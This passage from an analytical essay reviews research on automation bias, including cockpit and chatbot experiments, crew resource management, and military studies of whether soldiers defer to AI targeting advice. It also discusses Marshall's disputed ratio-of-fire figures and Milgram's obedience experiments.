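*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) describes a companion experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center that tested professional pilots in two-person crews. Skitka reports that automation bias persisted there too. The experiment had no equivalent group of solo pilots, so it can't show whether a trained colleague reduces the bias, only that one doesn't eliminate it.

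Adding a reviewer also means rejecting more correct outputs. If two independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of correct outputs and either can block an attack, together they will reject 19%. A second reviewer with a different sensor may well be worth the extra rejections, but one who looks at the same screen probably isn't, unless the first is often too busy to look at it at all.

### Rank in the cockpit

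A junior officer who notices an error still has to get the senior one to act on it. In the example above, the junior would notice 70% of the errors that the senior misses, which is 21% of all errors. If the senior listens only half of the time, 10.5% of errors will go uncorrected even though the junior noticed them. Adding the 9% that neither noticed brings the total to 19.5%. The officers' misses are independent here, but the crew leaves as many errors uncorrected as it would if the senior always listened and their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

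Airlines learned from accidents that crew members may not alert a captain effectively to danger. In 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, killing ten people. The captain had been dealing with a landing-gear problem. The other two crew members knew fuel was running low, but either did not grasp how urgent this was or failed to get it across to him.

In a 1994 study, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. It found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another's errors in 31 of them. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. One explanation is that first officers are more hesitant to correct captains than captains are to correct first officers. But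 captains may also take the controls on more difficult flights. And because the NTSB looked only at accidents, it couldn't count the times a first officer spoke up and prevented one.

Airlines responded with crew resource management, training that aims to make full use of everyone in the crew. Shively, Lachter and colleagues write that it includes ensuring pilots draw on their teammates' opinions and particular abilities. Airlines later extended it to cabin crew and ground staff, and hospitals adopted it too. The captain still makes the final decision, but first officers learn that voicing doubts is part of their job, so they can speak up without seeming to defy the captain. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft and air traffic control have also improved, so it is hard to say how much this training contributed.

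It should help most in a military team whose members can talk to one another, such as a missile battery crew. It is harder to apply along a whole chain of command. The National Academies' *Team Leadership and Crew Coordination* describes a tank crew as a small group within a larger set of groups, and its commander as having to coordinate with other tanks and units as well as direct the crew. A gunner might persuade the tank commander that a target looks wrong, but the order to fire might still come from a headquarters that neither can easily question.

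### Boeing, Airbus and the final say

Aircraft designers have to decide what happens when a pilot and a computer disagree. The flight computers on modern Airbus airliners normally stop the pilot from exceeding certain limits, such as how steeply the aircraft can bank. On Boeing's 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the pilot can push past it. The Airbus design protects passengers from a panicking pilot, while the Boeing design lets the pilot exceed a limit in an emergency that the designers didn't foresee.

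The authority to override a machine is of little use to a pilot who doesn't understand what the machine is doing. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software acting on readings from a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The pilots had switches that could have disabled the system. But Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash, and the crews had to work out what was wrong amid other warnings. By Kahn's standard for human agency, they had the authority to override the machine but lacked the information and time to use it well.

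### Wrong answers from a chatbot

The aids in the cockpit experiments gave alerts or short instructions. A chatbot can also give reasons for its answer, which might help people spot a mistake or make it more convincing. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total.

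Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to the chatbot could consult it or not. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models, but this matters little because the researchers decided when it would be wrong.

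In the first experiment, people with access to a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it wasn't. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people who worked alone.

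Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every case in which somebody consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer as surrender, which probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. People without the chatbot also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed its bad advice might have made the same mistake alone.

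The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did. It is an average over all the puzzles the chatbot would have got wrong, but people consulted it on only 53% of those. If access made no difference on the rest, wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people saw it.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% compared with 74.6%), but they were worse at finding the right answer themselves. On a puzzle without the chatbot, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles where it was wrong was 12.1% with the time limit and 20.4% without it. So a hurried officer might reject a machine's wrong advice about as often as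 an unhurried one, but be less likely to know what to do instead.

A time limit also made good advice more valuable. When the chatbot was accurate, people under the limit who used it at least twice got 71.3% of the puzzles right, more than double the share people got right alone. This supports the argument for relying on accurate machines when time is short.

Time pressure affected professional pilots similarly. Mosier describes a 2007 experiment in which pilots who saw conflicting indicators took longer and double-checked more. When the experimenters pressed them for a quick diagnosis, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate.

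In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so their reliance was better calibrated, not just lower, although they still followed most of the wrong advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. An armed force could reward accuracy, but it would struggle to provide such quick and reliable feedback outside an exercise.

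### From the cockpit to a command post

We can infer little about the error rates to expect in war from the rates in these experiments. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events out of 100, and the Wharton chatbot was wrong about half the time. A military system might fail much less often, in which case its users might check it less. The students and puzzle-solvers also had almost nothing to lose, while an officer knows a mistake can kill. The pilots in the simulator were trained for a job with deadly risks and followed the false fire warning anyway, but they knew they weren't really in the air.

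Checking was also unusually easy in these experiments. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and the puzzles could be solved with a little arithmetic. An officer who doubts a target nomination may have only an old photograph and an ambiguous radio intercept to compare it with, and the enemy may be trying to deceive both the officer and the software. Checks will catch fewer errors under these conditions.

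The findings about attention and shared displays are more likely to transfer, because they depend on how people work rather than on what they are deciding. An officer who answers radio calls while software ranks radar tracks divides attention much as the students did. The officers in the air-defence example all saw the software's "hostile" label, so they were no more independent than two students at one monitor. The failure of the "must verify" instruction suggests that relying on a written rule may not work in a military force either, though soldiers may take an order more seriously than students take an experimenter's request.

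People in a command post face different personal risks from pilots. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may die with the passengers, and so has a strong reason to check. An officer who approves a strike from a distant headquarters doesn't share the danger with the people at the target. An air-defence crew may be in danger, but mainly from failing to fire at a real missile, so fear for their own lives would push them towards accepting the machine's warning.

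## Do soldiers defer to machines? The military experiments

Few researchers have tested soldiers directly, and their results seem to conflict. West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice from an AI. Israeli personnel approved more strikes based on advice from human intelligence officers than on advice from software, and Australian cadets seemed to ignore the software. But civilians in a simulated drone task often changed correct answers because a machine gave different ones. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers set up the tasks and what they counted.

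### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simple military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail and wing tips to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They practised five times, with feedback and no time limit, then did ten more rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

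After most answers, a "team member" offered a recommendation, and participants could then switch their answer or keep it. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Whatever the description, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right.

The main measure is how often people switched. When the advice came from the AI, Horowitz and Kahn's model predicts that people with the least background in AI would switch 20% of the time, those with more background 25%, and those with the most 16%. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

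The evidence for the falling half of the curve is weak. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the background scale, which runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of more than 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Based on the published coefficients, the 16% rate corresponds to a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, about the highest score in the sample, the predicted rate is about 19%. The model's curve peaks at about 0.42, but the raw averages peak at around 0.2, so it isn't clear how much knowledge a person needs before over-reliance starts to fall.

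Someone who switches may be correcting a mistake, so switching isn't the same as automation bias either. A more useful measure is the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people judge when to follow it.

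A bigger problem is that most participants were bad at the task. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice.

Advice that is right half the time contradicts a person's first answer in half of all rounds, however skilled the person is. If a share *q* of first answers is right, each switch lowers the chance of being right from *q* to 1 − *q*. Switching in a share *s* of the disagreements therefore lowers overall accuracy by *s*(*q* − ½). For a person who switches in half of the disagreements, accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points from a starting level of 53%, and by 13.5 points from 77%.

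Participants switched in 23% of all rounds with advice from either source. The advice contradicted them in only about half of those rounds, so they switched in up to 46% of disagreements. That is a lot of deference, but it did little harm because their initial answers were barely better than chance.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets came from a compulsory international relations course, so the sample wasn't limited to those studying technology, though fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

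The main analysis covers only rounds with AI advice in the easier half of the task, where participants could work out the answer by eye.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all analysed rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of all analysed rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
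| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The 8.3% figure measures the same behaviour as the 3.9% figure, but is about twice as high because it counts only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of the total. The predictions also adjust for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. These don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times.

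Kahn and colleagues describe the figures of about 45% as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The number of rounds casts doubt on this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as averse to algorithms.

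If so, the highest possible score for aversion was about 50%, because the advice was right in only about half of the rounds, and both groups came close to that maximum just by seldom switching. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. But if many of the "rejections" were agreements, the problem is worse, and the 45% is almost no use for measuring how often soldiers turn down good advice.

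The same problem affects the figures for wrong advice, but here correcting for it favours the cadets. Wrong advice could mislead people only if their first answer was right. If they were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer in about 11% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, and civilians did so in about 35%. These are rough estimates, since people were probably less accurate with a time limit, but the real gap may be wider than the published one.

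### Was it the training?

West Point's training could explain the difference, but so could the cadets' much greater skill at identifying aircraft. The cadets had good reason to stick to their answers, while the civilians were close to guessing.

The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but this probably removes little of the difference in skill, because five yes-or-no rounds measure skill too noisily. If every civilian had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The actual figure was 25, so most of the variation in the civilians' scores was probably noise. The low scores may also mean that many civilians weren't paying attention, which would make them a poor comparison for cadets who had volunteered for a test at their own academy.

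Another difficulty is that the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, and by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot make things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task hadn't changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. They add that the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training, but this assumes what the comparison is meant to show. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets.

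The cadets scored much higher than the civilians on AI background, but once the analysis separated the two groups, that background did not predict who followed wrong advice. This counts against the idea that teaching people about AI made the difference. General military training or the academy's selective admissions could still explain it. Testing cadets on arrival and again at graduation, alongside students at an equally selective civilian university, would help to separate these explanations.

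The cadets do seem to have paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. For civilians the figures were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the contrast between the descriptions is more reliable than the exact percentages.)

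When people have nothing else to go on, calibrated reliance requires them to take a system's test record into account. But in this experiment, the description of the system's testing was unrelated to how often its advice was right. A force that tells its officers a system is thoroughly tested should expect the most attentive of them to rely on it more. If the force is wrong, their attention to what they were told will lead them to rely on the system too much.

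### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real targeting work. Its abstract, reproduced on Schneier's security blog in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that tested a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting.

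The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* sets out the question behind the project. Personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human intelligence because they worry about AI's limitations and about who would answer for its mistakes.

The participants preferred intelligence from humans to intelligence from machines, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the gap in approvals between the two sources. Shereshevsky writes that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he calls the research a single study with clear limitations.

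The result counts against Cummings's theory of the moral buffer. If software made it easier to shift responsibility, people should have approved more strikes on its recommendation, especially when civilians were likely to die. One possible explanation is that a human intelligence officer is an even better buffer. An officer who vouches for a target can be questioned and punished if it turns out to be a family home, so the approver has someone else to blame.

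An approver can accept fewer strike nominations from software than from officers and still rely on the software too much or too little. Suppose that half the nominations from each source are wrong, and that an approver accepts 80% of the officers' nominations and 70% of the software's. The approver trusts the software less but still accepts at least 40% of its wrong nominations.

For the same reason, it isn't obvious that closing the gap was an improvement. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, led to more thoughtful evaluations. But extra detail can make a bad recommendation more persuasive, as the chatbot's explanations may have done in Shaw and Nave's experiments. A good test of the explanations would measure how often people approve wrong nominations, and how often they approve right ones, with and without explanations.

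The participants may also have been unusually cautious. Press reports about Israel's use of AI in Gaza had made the subject controversial, and officers may trust software less when they know researchers are watching than they do at work. Accounts of what approvers did in Gaza are a separate kind of evidence, and some describe very quick approvals.

### When soldiers can see for themselves

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested a different tool, vision AI, which draws a box around an object on a screen and labels it, for example as a vehicle or a building. In an earlier pilot study, the team had looked at how such labels might affect moral decisions and recommended a more tightly controlled experiment.

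In the follow-up, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner with a remote-controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In some, a stranger in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In others, a man or a woman with a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The trainees had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They fired by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse. The clips had correct labels, incorrect labels or none.

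The labels made no detectable difference, whether they were correct or not, apparently because the trainees trusted their own eyes. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will take notice of it.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The trainees made 972 decisions, or 324 for each kind of clip if the three kinds came up equally often. If wrong labels raised the share of bad decisions from 15% to 20%, an experiment of this size would miss the difference more than half the time. One extra bad decision in every 20 could still mean many deaths in a long war.

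In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues give a longer account of the research and limit the finding to fairly straightforward situations in which people feel confident about what they see. This restriction is important because a commander at headquarters may have only the label to rely on, unlike a gunner who can see a phone in someone's hand and doesn't need the label.

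In a 2024 experiment by Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and Wagner, participants were less sure of what they had seen. They were civilians in a simulated drone task who saw images only briefly and had to decide from memory whether a target was an enemy. A machine then gave its own answer, which was random. When the answers differed, participants often reversed choices that had been correct. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites the experiment as an example of over-trust in decisions to kill.

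These participants were civilians, and they could not look at the evidence again after receiving the machine's advice. They gave this random advice far more weight than it deserved in a task explicitly about killing, although a careful person might reasonably give a second opinion some weight as their memory fades. This makes it hard to argue that high stakes alone deter people from relying on machines.

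### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are mostly experienced officers preparing for senior posts. He used a conjoint survey, in which people judge a series of imaginary systems whose features vary at random. The researcher can then estimate how much each feature matters to them without asking about it directly.

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise and remained under some human control. International oversight also raised their trust, as did a good balance between mission success and harm to civilians and soldiers. He argues that these findings contradict earlier claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

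It does show that officers have nuanced opinions about AI, but these may not determine how they act at a screen. For example, nearly all the pilots in Mosier's simulator acted on a fire message that they later called insufficient evidence. An officer could say in a survey that human control is essential and then approve 50 nominations in an hour without opening the evidence for any of them.

The West Point experiment recorded both opinions of AI and behaviour. Among civilians, those who thought AI is generally more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. Yet whether advice came from the AI or a human analyst made no statistically significant difference to how often either group followed it. Civilians switched in 12.1% of rounds with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, and cadets in 6.5%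 and 6.1%. Attitudes to AI also did not predict who followed its wrong advice.

Surveys are still useful for studying decisions made before anyone uses a system. Senior officers help decide which systems to buy, how to test them and what procedures to write, and their opinions probably matter more there. Lushenko also suggests that military culture shapes whether people adopt AI, because leaders set the norms their subordinates follow. A junior officer who privately distrusts a system may use it anyway if the commander praises it. Surveys of individual officers can't detect this, and neither can experiments in which everyone works alone.

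### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What they had to go on | What the researchers measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 civilians | A partly hidden aircraft | Switching after advice | 23% of rounds |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | The same | Switching to wrong AI advice | Cadets less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Intelligence from software or officers | Approval of strikes | Higher for officers, until people saw more detail |
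| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Video of the person | Correct decisions to shoot or not | No detectable effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | Memory of a brief image | Reversals after random advice | Frequent |
| Lushenko | US war-college officers | Descriptions of imaginary systems | Stated trust | Depended on purpose, precision and oversight |

The results differ partly because the studies count reversals differently. Horowitz and Kahn's 23% is low compared with the drone task, but the figure is up to 46% when counted as a share of disagreements, which is much closer. The civilians in the two experiments may therefore have behaved in fairly similar ways. The cadets look different even when counted the same way, since they switched only roughly 11% of the time when wrong advice contradicted a right answer. Either their training or one of their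 other advantages made them harder to mislead.

The amount of independent evidence participants had explains more of the difference between the experiments. The Australian trainees could see the weapon or phone and ignored the labels, while the civilians in the drone task had only their memory to check the machine's output against. The cadets were in between, since they saw partly hidden aircraft that they had learned to recognise. In the air-defence example, the radar operator would therefore be more likely to resist a false label than the commander who approves the shot.

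Whether people answer before or after seeing the machine's advice may also matter. In the aircraft task, they answered first, and the screen then reminded them of their answer. Most people don't like to contradict themselves, so this probably made them less likely to follow the machine. Military software usually shows the label or nomination before the officer has formed an opinion. Skitka's students, who received instructions without first committing to an answer, followed 65% of the wrong ones. But people in the drone task also answered first and often deferred to the machine, so committing to an answer doesn't help much if one isn't confident in it.

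High stakes can make people either more or less willing to rely on a machine. In the Israeli experiments, the obvious danger was killing civilians, and doubting the software meant not attacking. A missile-defence crew faces the opposite pressure, so an officer who is reluctant to rely on software when approving a strike might still accept an alarm without question.

The experiments were also short. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the West Point survey, and the Australian clips add up to about four minutes. That isn't long enough for anyone to grow complacent, because complacency usually develops after a machine has been right for a long time. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong half the time. Nobody told the participants this, but those who had done well in practice could have noticed that the adviser often seemed mistaken.

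None of the experiments tested how people respond when a machine fails to flag a real threat, either. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer, so Kahn and colleagues could only measure commission errors. The 3.9% figure doesn't show whether cadets would notice an enemy aircraft that the software had missed.

These results support, at most, the conclusion that soldiers don't automatically defer to software when they have time, evidence of their own and nobody telling them what to do. This is a real objection to the claim that human approval is always a formality. But the results don't show what soldiers do when a commander wants 200 nominations cleared by noon.

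### An experiment that would settle more

Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams to test what happens when an organisation's procedures call for too much trust in an algorithm. They also suggest testing sergeants, older officers and other branches of the military. A stronger experiment would have serving teams work full shifts at the pace they expect in war, with their normal ranks and equipment.

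The researchers would plant wrong nominations among the right ones, each with evidence that would expose the error to anyone who checked. They would also include some real threats that the software missed, to measure omission errors. Some teams would see nominations credited to human analysts, which would show whether people defer to machines in particular or to any adviser. Some officers would record their own judgment before seeing the software's.

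The orders should also vary, to separate obedience from automation bias. A commander would tell some teams to clear a fixed number of nominations each hour and others to open the evidence behind every nomination. Each group would work both slow and fast shifts. If checking fell sharply only on fast shifts, the main problem would be pace.

Besides counting approvals, the researchers would need to log which evidence each person opened, as Bahner and colleagues did in their simulated plant, and whether a junior member's doubts reached the commander. They would need both records because a wrong nomination that nobody noticed calls for a different remedy from one that a sergeant noticed but kept quiet about.

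Realistic error rates would require a lot of testing. To distinguish reliably between teams that approve 20% of wrong nominations and teams that approve 40%, the researchers would need about 80 wrong nominations under each set of conditions. If the software were wrong 1% of the time, a team would have to review 8,000 nominations, which would take 40 shifts at 200 per shift. In practice the researchers would need even more nominations, because decisions by the same team tend to be similar. Making the software wrong 10% of the time would cut the 40 shifts to four, but the teams would soon learn to distrust it.

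Armed forces could avoid some of the cost by planting errors in exercises they already run. A few wrong nominations per exercise would add up to a usable sample over a year, and the crews wouldn't know which ones were planted. Exercises can also reproduce fatigue, boredom and an impatient commander, which the experiments so far have left out, though they can't reproduce the fear of killing the wrong people or of failing to stop a real missile.

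## Do training and hierarchy remove hesitation?

The belief that armies can train hesitation out of soldiers comes largely from S.L.A. Marshall, a journalist who became a US Army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that only 15 to 25% of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a given battle. He attributed this mainly to a fear of aggression, learned in civilian life, that kept them from killing if they could avoid it. He later reported that 55% fired in the Korean War and more than 90% in Vietnam, and his supporters credited new training for the increase.

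Cummings draws on Dave Grossman's work on distance and killing. Grossman built a larger theory on these figures in *On Killing* (1995), where he argues that most people have a deep resistance to killing, which Western armies learned to overcome after 1945 by conditioning their recruits. Instead of bull's-eyes, recruits shot at man-shaped targets that popped up without warning and fell when hit. Repetition made the shot automatic, and the falling target rewarded it. If Grossman is right, similar drills might teach an officer to approve a target as soon as it appears on a screen.

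Historians have found little evidence behind Marshall's figures. American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* (1989) describes how Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Europe, looked for their source and took his doubts to Roger Spiller, an Army historian who was already suspicious. In *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, Spiller (1988) pointed out that Marshall claimed to have interviewed about 400 rifle companies, at two to four days each. Even on a generous estimate, the interviews would have lasted until late 1946, more than a year after the war ended. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no counts of who fired, and the assistant who usually sat in on the interviews couldn't remember him asking.

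Marshall had some support. In a letter to *American Heritage*, a wartime colleague insisted that he and Marshall had discussed how many men fired, and said he too believed that many American soldiers weren't aggressive. But he attributed the statistics to Marshall alone. For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, an officer who escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered that Marshall held open-ended group conversations, in which firing came up only incidentally, and took few notes. Chambers concludes that Marshall's Second World War figure "was probably a guess".

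Marshall's explanation would be doubtful even if his figures were right. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, points out that Marshall questioned each company about a single action, so he couldn't have known whether the same men held their fire every time. If chance decided which 20% fired in each battle, 89% of the men would have fired at least once within ten battles. A soldier might also hold his fire because he was exhausted, couldn't see a target or had orders to wait.

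Hesitation can result from good training as well as from a lack of it. Canadian trainers in that war taught soldiers to wait, because early shots wasted ammunition and gave away their position. Engen found that Canadian infantry officers who commented on the volume of rifle fire in wartime questionnaires usually complained of too much and never of too little. A former infantry officer wrote in another letter to American Heritage that a rifleman without orders is usually right to do nothing, since firing on his own initiative could kill his comrades.

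Marshall saw the opposite problem himself on Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943. According to American Heritage, an engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees, and soldiers began shooting at trees and bushes. The engineer later admitted he had heard firing but seen no enemy. Officers shouted at the men to stop, but the shooting continued. Each burst of gunfire seemed to confirm the false report, much as the repeated "hostile" labels did in the air-defence example.

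### What the drills changed

Armies did train soldiers to respond fast, whether or not Marshall's figures were accurate. In *TRAINFIRE I*, McFann, Hammes and Taylor (1955) tested a new US Army rifle course, which they trace to an Idaho civilian's letter to President Eisenhower. Like Marshall, they wrote that hastily trained replacements in the Second World War "frequently failed to fire at all". Chambers thinks Marshall's claims contributed to changes in infantry training, though others clearly wanted them too.

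The conventional course taught recruits to shoot at fixed targets at known distances. The new one taught them to find partly hidden targets, judge the range and hit them. It took 16 fewer hours and 34 fewer rounds per recruit, yet its recruits found more targets and hit more of those they found. The magazine Army Reserve Marksman describes a version of the course with pop-up silhouettes that appeared briefly, at irregular intervals and unknown ranges.

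This is good evidence that realistic practice makes soldiers quicker and more accurate. It is weak evidence about resistance to killing, because the recruits shot at targets rather than people. The researchers tested whether recruits could find and hit a target, but not whether they could recognise a figure they shouldn't shoot. If every silhouette is an enemy, a recruit can do well without learning to hold fire. Many armies and police forces now include unarmed figures in such drills, which rewards restraint as well as speed.

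A drill can have the same flaw when the cue comes from a machine. If every alarm in an exercise is genuine, a crew that responds instantly will get the best score and never practise doubting an alarm. Kahn and colleagues' account of the Patriot crews suggests something like this can happen. Training based on a mistaken belief can also be dangerous. American Heritage describes an inexperienced American lieutenant in Vietnam who jumped up during an ambush and emptied his rifle while the experienced South Vietnamese soldiers around him took cover. His instructors had taught him that only a quarter of troops fire, so he had to set an example.

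### Milgram's obedience experiments

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter told them to give another man an electric shock each time he made a mistake, raising the voltage in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer objected, the experimenter used up to four set phrases to urge him on. Milgram varied the arrangement many times.

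| Condition | Continued to the end |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline: the experimenter is in the room and the victim protests from next door | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| The experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (about 22%) |
| Two fellow "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The volunteer assists while another person gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0 of 20 |

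The variation between conditions is more useful for understanding an armed force than the often-quoted 65%. Obedience fell sharply when the experimenter wasn't watching, and some volunteers gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while telling him over the telephone that they were raising the voltage. An officer whose commander can't see the screen might similarly report following a procedure when he isn't, whether the procedure is harmful or a sensible check.

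Most military work, including the air-defence example, resembles Milgram's assisting condition because several people contribute to the killing and none has to feel solely responsible for it. If Milgram's result carries over, dividing the work could make people more compliant, even though it also gives more people a chance to object. Software divides the work further by taking over steps that a person might have refused to perform.

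The refusing peers gave the volunteer no new authority, but they showed him that he could refuse and that other people also thought the orders were wrong. An approver working alone at a screen may never learn that two colleagues rejected similar nominations that morning. If the software displayed those rejections, approvers might find it easier to object. They might also start copying rejections without checking them, so it would be important to display the reasons too.

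Milgram thought people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a rival explanation, "engaged followership", in which the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals and thought they were contributing to something worthwhile.

Haslam and Reicher point to the phrases the experimenter used to urge people to continue. The fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is the most like an order. When the psychologist Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in 2009, nobody who heard it continued. This is weak evidence by itself, because only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth phrase. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore ran an online experiment in 2014 that gave each participant only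 one of the phrases. An appeal to the needs of the research worked better than the fourth phrase. But their task, applying unpleasant words to increasingly pleasant groups of people, was far milder than giving shocks.

If people obey because they give up responsibility, commanders should make each person who approves a machine's recommendation personally answerable. If they obey because they believe in the goal, how the commander defines success matters more. An officer who thinks the software helps to protect his comrades may follow it eagerly without being ordered to, while one who thinks it is killing families needlessly may resist even under pressure. Both explanations could be partly right, since a person can believe in a cause and still feel less responsible for what it requires.

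It is also uncertain how many volunteers believed the shocks were real. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, most said they did, but Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that those who believed it were less likely to obey. Obedience to an order that really caused harm might therefore be lower than 65%. But soldiers face punishment for disobedience, whereas Milgram's volunteers could walk out and keep their payment.

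### Agency under orders

In a 2016 experiment, the psychologist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues tried to measure how orders affect the sense of agency. People took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could press one key to give the victim a real, painful shock and earn a little money, or another key to do neither. In some rounds the agent chose freely, and in others an experimenter stood by and gave an order. Each key press produced a tone a fraction of a second later, and the agent estimated the delay.

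The method relies on intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than an involuntary movement and what follows it. In an invented example, if the real delay is 500 milliseconds, someone might estimate 400 after a free choice and 450 after an order. Researchers would interpret the longer estimate as a weaker sense of agency. Caspar and colleagues found longer estimates when people acted under orders, as well as a weaker brain response to the tone.

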